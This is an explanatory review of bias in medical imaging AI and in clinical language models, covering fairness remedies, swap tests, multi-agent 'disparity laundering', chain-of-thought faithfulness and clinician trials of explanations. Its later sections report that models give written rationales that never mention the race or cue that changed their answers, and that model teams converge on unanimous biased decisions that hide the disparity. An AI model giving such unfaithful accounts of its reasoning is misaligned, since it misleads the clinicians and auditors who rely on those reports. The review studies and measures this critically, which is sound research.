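*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest study of these remedies. It first appeared as a preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). The researchers used six public X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and trained 3,456 networks on one of them, MIMIC-CXR. They trained one network for each combination of four labels (no finding, pleural effusion, pneumothorax and enlarged heart), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO and two kinds of adversarial training.

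The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network missed. With ordinary training, it reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Networks that encoded age, race or sex more strongly also tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax.

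On new images from MIMIC-CXR, an ordinary network for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 points between the two age groups. Both GroupDRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC, so a developer who tested only on this dataset would reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved.

### The gap at another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on the other five collections. Networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, so choosing the fairest network on MIMIC-CXR would have worked well, but it was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination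 of sex and race, where the same choice would probably have made predictions elsewhere less fair.

A gap can also appear where there was almost none. The researchers trained an ordinary network on CheXpert, from Stanford, to predict "no finding" and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. In the CheXpert data, the rates of false "no finding" results for men and women differed by only 0.1 points, which was not significant. In the Boston data the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The preprint gives a formula for separating these effects:

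gap at the new hospital = gap at home + change for women − change for men

The two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.2 points. Closing the gap at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was hardly any gap there to close. The developer would have needed to find out why the move affected women more.

Overall error rates can also change in different ways. In the Boston example, the network missed more illness, whereas *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found that models typically kept a high sensitivity at other institutions but raised more false alarms. The receiving hospital therefore needs its own labelled images to check the threshold, and enough of them to estimate the error rates in each group.

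Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that equal error rates do carry over to a new hospital if only the disease rate in each group changes. The images of sick patients must look the same as before, and so must those of healthy patients. A network that misses 10% of sick men and 10% of sick women will then miss 10% of each at the new hospital too. In practice, hospitals seldom differ only in disease rates. Yang and colleagues found that their collections differed significantly in both disease rates and images.

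### Choosing a network without data from the new hospital

A developer may have to choose between networks before seeing any patients from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues tested eight selection rules that used only home data, across 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute. They considered only networks whose AUC was close to the best, and compared each rule's choice with the network that was fairest on the outside data.

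Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to a smaller average gap on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap on outside data. The direction of these results is useful, but the p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, are far too small for 42 overlapping comparisons.

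This finding seems to conflict with the argument that encoding group information is not unfair in itself. Part of the explanation is that the argument covers test patients who come from the same population as the training patients. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved limits on removing group information in that case in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. As *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* puts it, removal then either takes out nothing that ordinary training would have encoded or harms performance. At a new hospital, the link between group and disease may be different, so information that helped at the original hospital can mislead the network, and removing it may help.

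Removal is also rarely complete. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information accurately, and they suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because the methods only weakened it. If two networks are about equally accurate and no local data exist, it is therefore reasonable to choose the one that encodes demographic information more weakly, but this does not replace a test at the new hospital.

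### When the training data contain too few women

Remedies that use a patient's sex during training need enough examples of both sexes. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, built training sets from the ISIC skin archive with seven mixes of men and women, from all male to all female. They compared an ordinary network, an adversarial one and a "reinforcing" one, which learned to predict the patient's sex as a second task. They tested each network on equal numbers of men and women.

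No method was clearly the most accurate overall. When most of the training patients were men, all three networks did better on men. When the data were balanced or mostly female, the reinforcing network showed no gap between men and women, but the ordinary network didn't either, so this result is little evidence that the second task helped.

It may have failed on mostly male data because it had not learned to recognise women, and so could not use a patient's sex to treat men and women more equally. When only 5% of the training patients were women, its average squared error in predicting sex was 0.96 for women and 0.001 for men, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible, so it classified almost every woman as a man. The adversarial network may have had the same problem, but its software did not output predictions of sex.

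Rebalancing did not solve the problem for age. AUC declined from the youngest patients to the oldest in every training mix, including one where 35% of the patients were over 80 and only 5% were 50 or younger. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and uneven pigment in older skin hide signs of cancer. If so, a developer may need better images or different features for older patients, not just more older patients in the training data.

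The researchers also tested the networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil and magnified skin images from Italy, and performance fell on both. Adversarial networks trained mostly on women had shown little or no gap between women and men on the ISIC images, but they did better on women in both outside sets. The study used five random splits of the data and no significance tests, so small differences may be due to chance. However, this change is consistent with the chest X-ray results.

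### A method that evens out certainty

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* covered a training method called CMAC-MMD. The story's primary source is an article in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Zhang, Dunn and colleagues had released earlier as a preprint, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (2025).

The method applies to networks that match an image to a written diagnosis. For each training image, it computes how decisively the network prefers the right text:

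certainty = similarity to the correct text − similarity to the closest incorrect text

It then adds a penalty to the loss when the distribution of certainty differs between groups, such as women over 60 and men under 40. The penalty uses MMD, which failed in the feature-separation test but is a better choice here because the aim is to make distributions match. Developers need each patient's age and sex for training, but hospitals don't need to enter them when using the network.

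On the HAM10000 skin images, Zhang and colleagues reduced the largest difference in sensitivity among six groups from 0.50 to 0.26, while the AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. Two older methods, conditional adversarial training and reweighting, did almost as well, with gaps of 0.27 and 0.28 and an AUC of 0.97 each. GroupDRO, which had closed an age gap on chest X-rays, left a gap of 0.46 here and lowered the AUC to 0.92, so a method that works on one dataset may do little on another.

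The size of the improvement is uncertain because the youngest groups had few cancers. The test set included 13 malignant lesions in women aged 40 or under and eight in men of that age. The number missed fell from five to two for the women and from three to two for the men. The paper's counts of missed cancers also imply a smaller change in the largest gap, from about 0.28 to 0.20.

On the outside collection BCN20000, the new method reduced the gap from 0.23 with ordinary training to 0.15, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76. For glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness, the gap on the home data fell from 0.41 to 0.31. But the improved network still missed 521 of 721 cases (72%), compared with 549 before, so it would be a poor screening tool for every group.

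### Worse calibration and levelling down

Narrowing the gap in missed illness between groups can make risk estimates less reliable, since equal error rates and good calibration conflict when the groups' disease rates differ. Yang and colleagues found that, for the "no finding" label, networks with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. The fairer networks also had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, a summary of how many alerts are correct across different thresholds.

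Another drawback is levelling down, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) defines as achieving fairness by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst. In the earlier test set, a network found 81 of 90 ill patients in group A and 6 of 10 in group B. A developer could close the gap by lowering A's sensitivity to 60%, but the network would then miss 27 more ill patients in A and find no more in B. Raising B's sensitivity to 90% would also close the gap, and the network would find three more ill patients.

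The fairness gap is zero in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it which one has happened. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to the practice of measuring fairness only by the disparity between groups. It accepts that improving results for the worse-served group can be slow and costly, may require new data and is not always possible. Still, no patient benefits from the extra missed illness in group A. A developer should therefore report each group's error rates before and after a remedy, and treat a smaller gap as an improvement only if results got better for the worse-served group.

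### When the attribute bears on the disease

Removing a scanner marker from a network's calculation is safe in principle because the marker is not a sign of disease. Sex and age, however, often do affect the risk of disease. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk. In such cases, they recommend matching the network's reliance on the attribute to the attribute's true causal effect instead of removing that reliance.

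Complete removal could make a network that classifies skin lesions much less accurate. In HAM10000, 37.7% of the lesions in men over 60 were malignant, compared with 6.3% in women aged 40 or under. By the bound that Parikh and colleagues use, if a network's internal values contained no information about age or sex, its error rates in these two groups would add up to at least 31 percentage points.

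In their experiments on a census dataset used to predict income, completely removing information about the group widened the gap in error rates it was meant to close, from 0.28 to 0.40, and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79. Hiding the group only among people with the same outcome reduced the gap to 0.08, with an AUC of 0.86, but calibration still became less equal between groups. Even this milder method is unsuitable when one group reaches hospital with more advanced disease.

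Whether a model should use race is harder to judge than whether it should use sex to predict breast cancer. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that this link can vary between places and over time. A network that learned the link in Boston could be wrong about patients in another city. The researchers let those who deploy the model decide whether to use race as a stand-in for such causes.

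## Testing language models that explain themselves in words

Doctors can ask a language model how urgent a case is and why, and get reasons in fluent prose. A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. Llama 3.3, one of the models tested below, has 70 billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues.

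Some models write step-by-step reasoning, called chain of thought, before the answer, and others add an explanation afterwards. A model predicts each new word from everything before it, so reasoning written first can affect the answer, but an explanation written afterwards can't. Both are output from the network, not a record of its calculations. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) note in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that some products show users only a summary of the reasoning, which a smaller model may have written.

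Nobody has fully audited the text used to train these models, and an audit might not predict their biases. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a much smaller model trained on known hospital notes. The researchers put eight combinations of race and gender into 98 clinical sentences and measured how the model's word probabilities changed. Of the significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the patterns in the notes. The paper attributes this to amplification inside the model, but some of the associations may come from the general text ClinicalBERT was trained on before the notes.

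### The swap test

To test a language model for bias, an auditor can give it the same case twice, change only the demographic descriptor, and compare the decisions and the wording. "A 47-year-old White male" becomes "a 47-year-old Black male", and everything else stays the same. For decisions about urgency, the result is an average difference:

gap = average over pairs of (level for the Black version − level for the White version)

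American emergency departments commonly grade urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, so a negative gap means the Black version gets more urgent care. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) compared 360 pairs of decisions in one of its tests. The Black version was rated more urgent in 23 pairs and the White version in six, which gives a gap of (−23 + 6) / 360 = −0.047 if each difference was one level.

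Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same case can get two different answers even without a swap. Random differences should go in both directions about equally often, but a split of 23 to 6 is lopsided. An auditor can also measure the randomness by running one version twice.

The swap test changes only the words that identify a patient's group, whereas groups of real patients compared by error rate may also differ in age, disease and hospital. The auditor also doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis. But the test only measures how the model responds to the words that the auditor changes. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. One internal feature of a language model could still predict the patient's race from these summaries with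 an AUC of 0.72, so a model could respond to race even when a note has no racial label to swap.

### The larger studies of 2025

The largest of these tests appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

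A preprint of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), covers 500 cases and 23 patient backgrounds and gives results for individual models. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless. The effects on urgency were much smaller, and only two of the nine models showed significant differences, of about 3%.

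With 23 backgrounds, nine models and four questions, there were 828 possible comparisons, about 41 of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The preprint's urgency result for Black patients in one model (p = 0.035) is therefore weak evidence, but the mental health results (p < 0.001) are much harder to attribute to chance. The differences in the published study remained after correction for multiple tests.

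Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o. *FairMedQA* (2025) used questions with known answers and turned 801 cases into 4,806 swapped pairs. Across 12 models, accuracy differed between demographic groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

### Teams of models that agree on a biased answer

Some developers combine several copies of a language model into a team, expecting the discussion to correct individual errors. Wang and colleagues tested whether such discussion also corrects bias. They ran five models on 120 emergency cases from a Boston hospital, with each team made up of five copies of the same model. The copies first answered independently, then revised their answers in two rounds after receiving other copies' answers. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

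The researchers varied which answers each copy received. It could be all the others, two neighbours in a ring, only the previous copy in a chain, or an exchange through a central hub. Each team worked on one version of the patient at a time, so no copy could compare the two. The gaps in the final decisions, averaged over three runs, were:

| Model | All see all | Ring | Chain | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
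| Qwen3 | −0.047 | −0.058 | −0.064 | −0.031 |
| Mistral | −0.069 | −0.019 | −0.053 | −0.025 |
| MedGemma | −0.053 | −0.058 | −0.039 | −0.039 |
| Phi-4 | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.039 | −0.042 |
| Llama | −0.039 | −0.044 | −0.061 | −0.050 |

The Black version got more urgent care in 57 of the 60 runs, and the gap was zero in the other three. Every run used the same 120 cases, so the runs are not independent confirmations. The agreement among five different models is more persuasive. The Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent care than the White version in nearly every combination of model and arrangement.

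One case shows how discussion can hide the difference. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure. All five copies put the White version at level 3. For the Black version, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but the two changed to level 2 after receiving the others' answers. Both final decisions were unanimous, so a reviewer who read either record alone would have found nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering".

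The paper also reports that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified its original gap, but the evidence for this is weaker. When all copies of Qwen3 shared answers, the gap went from −0.044 to −0.047, which is about as much as a one-level change in a single pair would move it (1/360, or about 0.003). The results show fairly clearly that discussion did not remove the bias, but they give little evidence about which arrangement makes it worse.

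Telling the model at the final step to ignore race, or hiding race from it, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 and in no consistent direction, because the five answers it received already reflected the patient's race. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Instructions may work better elsewhere, since one reduced racial differences in most of the tests that Ahsan and Wallace ran on another model. Developers therefore need to test an instruction on their own model.

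Wang and colleagues recommend giving each of the five copies a different version of the patient. When all the copies shared answers, this narrowed the gap between the copy given the Black version and the copy given the White version by 67% to 94%. In the chain, it widened the gap for three of the five models. Removing race from the text before any copy received it was simpler, makes the gap zero by construction, and barely affected accuracy. That seems the better choice when race is irrelevant to the decision and appears only as a label, though it won't remove indirect cues to race.

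### Why a shift towards urgency still matters

More urgent care for Black patients still counts as a finding, even though it might look harmless or like a correction for past neglect. The patients were identical except for the race label, so only the label could have caused a consistent difference in the decisions. Emergency departments also have limited staff, so moving one patient forward can make another wait. Other decisions may not favour the same group. When Ahsan and Wallace tested two sizes of the same model on whether to give pain medication, the smaller one favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

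No patient received care based on these decisions, and the study measured no health outcomes, so the result does not show that anyone was harmed. It also can't show which version got the right level of urgency. On the 60 cases used to check accuracy, the average error was roughly 0.7 to 1 level, and most of the models rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had. For four of the five models, the shift brought the Black version slightly closer to the hospital's rating. The models may therefore have rated the White version as not urgent enough, rather than the Black version as too urgent, though the hospital's ratings could also be biased.

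An audit of accuracy alone would probably have missed the problem in all of these systems, because the average error for the Black and White versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any combination.

### Stereotypes in the wording

A model can give the same answer but justify it differently when a question's demographic details change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) compared both the answers and the explanations of six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each question had six further versions, each adding a description that combined sex with White, Black or Hispanic identity. In 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), the model's answer differed from its answer to the original question.

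That figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex. If a question did not open with the patient's age, the software described the patient as 45, so one test question described the same patient first as a 45-year-old White man and then as a 25-year-old woman. The models' answers also varied somewhat at random, and the study does not report how often they changed when the question stayed the same. The paper's rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. These rates can't measure the same thing as the overall 20.3%, because all six models had the same number of comparisons and the average would then match the overall rate.

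Another language model, GPT-4o mini, checked the explanations for stereotypes and raised 3,128 flags. It classed 24 as clinically dangerous and 2,549 as misleading. The largest category was "Other", with 1,932 flags, followed by unsupported links between a group and a disease, with 514. No clinician checked the flags. Some came from the contradictory question about the 45-year-old man and the 25-year-old woman, where an explanation may be strange without reflecting a stereotype. The flags could help a clinician decide what to read first, but they are poor evidence of how common stereotypes are.

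### Testing whether the written reasons are faithful

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, an auditor adds a cue to the question, such as a colleague's suggested diagnosis, and finds the cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. She then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all switched answers

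If a cue changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. In the other 30 cases, a doctor would read only clinical arguments for an answer that the cue had changed.

A model can mention a cue without relying on it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore separates answers that the cue influenced from those where the model only used it to check a conclusion already reached on clinical grounds. The paper's cues look like ordinary clinical information, such as a patient's belief or a local practice.

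In a swap test, the cue is the patient's race. Wang and colleagues reran two of their models and required a written rationale for every decision. The final urgency differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs. None of the 1,983 rationales behind those decisions mentioned race.

Chance may have caused some of the 62 differences. If each difference was one level, the reported gaps imply that about 52 favoured the Black version and ten the White version. If chance works equally in both directions, it would account for about 20 differences, and the race label for the other 42 or so. Those 42 would still show that a rationale that doesn't mention race does not rule out its influence.

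A cue can affect a model's reasoning without appearing in it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined cases where a model gave a wrong answer suggested by a cue that its reasoning never mentioned, and tracked the probability of that answer as the reasoning progressed. The probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through when the cue was misleading evidence, and about 72% of the way through when the cue simply named an answer. The study had no matching reasoning without a cue for comparison, so part of the later rise may be the normal process of settling on an answer.

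Researchers have also tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinically meaningful words in medical questions. In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but the model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such changes affected neither the answer nor the reasoning. Accuracy also stayed the same when they corrupted the written reasoning or asked the models to answer without it.

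The 72.9% needs careful interpretation because two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Some edits changed only the patient's age or sex, which good reasoning might leave out. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning, the model still had the original question and could solve it again. The mountain sickness example is a clearer failure because the reasoning described a different question from the one asked.

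A cue may also make the reasoning matter less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that adding a cue sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning was almost as similar (96%) as when they gave the same answer twice. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

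Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers, though they accept that written reasoning can improve accuracy. The reasons are still worth an auditor's time, because one that cites a stereotype gives her something specific to test. But an explanation that shows no bias is weak evidence that the decision was fair.

### Tracing race and sex inside the model

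Since the written reasons may omit race, some researchers look for it in the model's internal values. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), they used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They asked a model called OLMo to invent patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. It made 98% of them female, although women are about 64% of real American patients. The researchers then copied in the values that the model had produced for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". They measured the effect on the probability p that the model would write "Male":

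rewrite score = (p after patching − p before) / (1 − p before)

If p rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.5 because the increase is half the largest possible. Patching one middle layer and at least doubling the copied values made every invented patient male. Race was harder to change. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one, which suggests that information about race is spread across more layers.

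Ahsan and Wallace looked for representations of race inside two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into features that people can try to name. In both versions, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American". The smaller version's feature also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

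The researchers then increased this feature while the model assessed whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients it classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller version and raised it by 9 in the larger one. Race did not appear as a factor in any of the written reasoning.

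These increases don't measure what would happen if a doctor wrote "Black" in a note. The researchers chose the strength of the change partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature also responds to violence and prison, so increasing it may have introduced those ideas directly. The experiment does show that the model internally links violence and prison with race, and that its written reasoning gave no sign of this link.

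### Corrections that failed on realistic tasks

If a feature carries a biased association, setting it to zero might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on invented patients. The table gives the share that the model described as Black:

| Condition | No correction | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
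| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They then used more realistic tasks. The models read summaries of real hospital stays and judged whether patients were at risk of these conditions, or read case descriptions and decided whether to give pain medication. Before any correction, swapping the patient's race significantly changed how strongly the models favoured "yes" over "no" in all five tests. Setting seven to nine race-related features to zero had no effect on this difference in three tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Applying the correction to five layers at once did no better.

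A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of the five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to output "yes" for White patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be mixed with clinical concepts in realistic notes. If so, removing every trace of race could also remove information needed for the diagnosis.

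*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) found similar limits in three other models. The study used sentences from real clinical notes. Some stated the patient's race, and others only hinted at it through a language or country of origin. The internal directions that identified Black patients were associated with words such as "African" when the note stated race, but with "Haiti" and "Caribbean" when it only hinted. Reversing the effect of selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left substantial bias. A correction aimed at the stated label could therefore miss the hints, and a swap test that changes only the label would not detect the remaining bias.

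## Finding out whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model

Auditors may not find every bias before a model reaches a hospital, so the clinician using it is often the last person who can catch a wrong prediction. Explanations are supposed to help her. For example, if a heat map shows that a network diagnosed pneumonia from a patient's collarbones, she should ignore the diagnosis. The FDA has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

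The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

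### A trial with models biased on purpose

In a trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and others at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have more than one.

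Each participant first judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had biased on purpose made the other three. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

The trial's registration, copied on the website Syfrah, describes three biases. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diseases were standard. The researchers did not tell participants which model they were seeing. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps, which appeared whenever a score was above 50 out of 100.

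For the age bias, the researchers took a network trained to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Low bone density is a sign of old age, and the network's heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs, which gave clinicians a clue that something was wrong.

| Predictions | Heat maps | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 73.0% | |
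| Standard model | no | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model | yes | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | no | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model | yes | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps may have helped a little, but they almost certainly did not undo the 11.3-point loss. The registered accuracy measure pools all three diseases, so the harm to the one diagnosis that was biased may have been larger.

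Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Jabbour said a related difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, got a more favourable result. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. Everyone saw the same AI score for each image, and some also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly) was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with heat maps, a gain of 4.7 points (interval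 1.1 to 8.3).

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of the clear images without heat maps and 23% with them.

Senoner and colleagues conclude that people with heat maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Both were true of the factory workers who inspected circuit boards in their parallel experiment. The radiologists with heat maps followed more of the correct predictions (82.1% compared with 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% compared with 57.7%). The AI's stated accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so the lower rate of overruling could be due to chance. Even so, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites this study as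 evidence that heat maps help experts overrule wrong predictions, but the experiment with radiologists does not support that.

The kind of explanation also matters, according to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some got local explanations, which drew a box around the relevant part of the X-ray. Others got global explanations, which showed a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

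| Advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was significant only when the advice was correct. Doctors also agreed more quickly with advice that came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes made them less inclined to check. All the advice in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

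Two smaller studies of experts differ on whether explanations improve accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 51 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8% with AI predictions alone and 81.0% with explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. The review rated eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

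### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears if an explanation mainly makes people more willing to accept a prediction. Its effect on accuracy then depends on how often the model is right:

net change = (share of cases where the model is right × change on those cases) + (share where it is wrong × change on those cases)

For the radiologists looking for lesions, heat maps raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 10% of the images, so the net change in ordinary accuracy was 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about +8 points. If a biased model were wrong for 70% of one patient group and the same two changes applied, the net change for that group would be 0.3 × 9.7 − 0.7 × 6.9, or about −2 points. The 6.9 is rough because it rests on five images, but the example shows how heat maps could raise accuracy on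 average while lowering it for the patients the model most often gets wrong.

The tasks also differed. A lesion is visible in one place, so a radiologist can check whether the bright spot on the heat map contains one. The clinicians in the Michigan trial had to combine an X-ray with the patient's history, examination and laboratory results, but the heat map covered only the X-ray. They also had to work out that bright bones meant the network was responding to age. The filter on the COPD images may have been even harder to spot, because heat maps are poor at showing changes that affect a whole image.

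*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found instead that explanations help when they are as right or as wrong as the prediction, and do harm when they aren't. For example, sound explanations misled people into agreeing with wrong diagnoses. If so, heat maps that highlighted irrelevant bones should have helped clinicians reject the biased predictions. The 2.3-point recovery is in the expected direction but too uncertain to support this account.

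Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased explanations lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, which could be why heat maps added only 1.5 points with the standard model. This is possible because the same clinicians saw both models. But lower trust should also have led them to reject more of the biased predictions, so it can't explain the main result.

### Lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured the effect of right and wrong predictions separately. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

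| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times out of six. They did the most harm when it was wrong, and if it had been wrong in more than about 42% of cases, lay people would have done better with no explanation.

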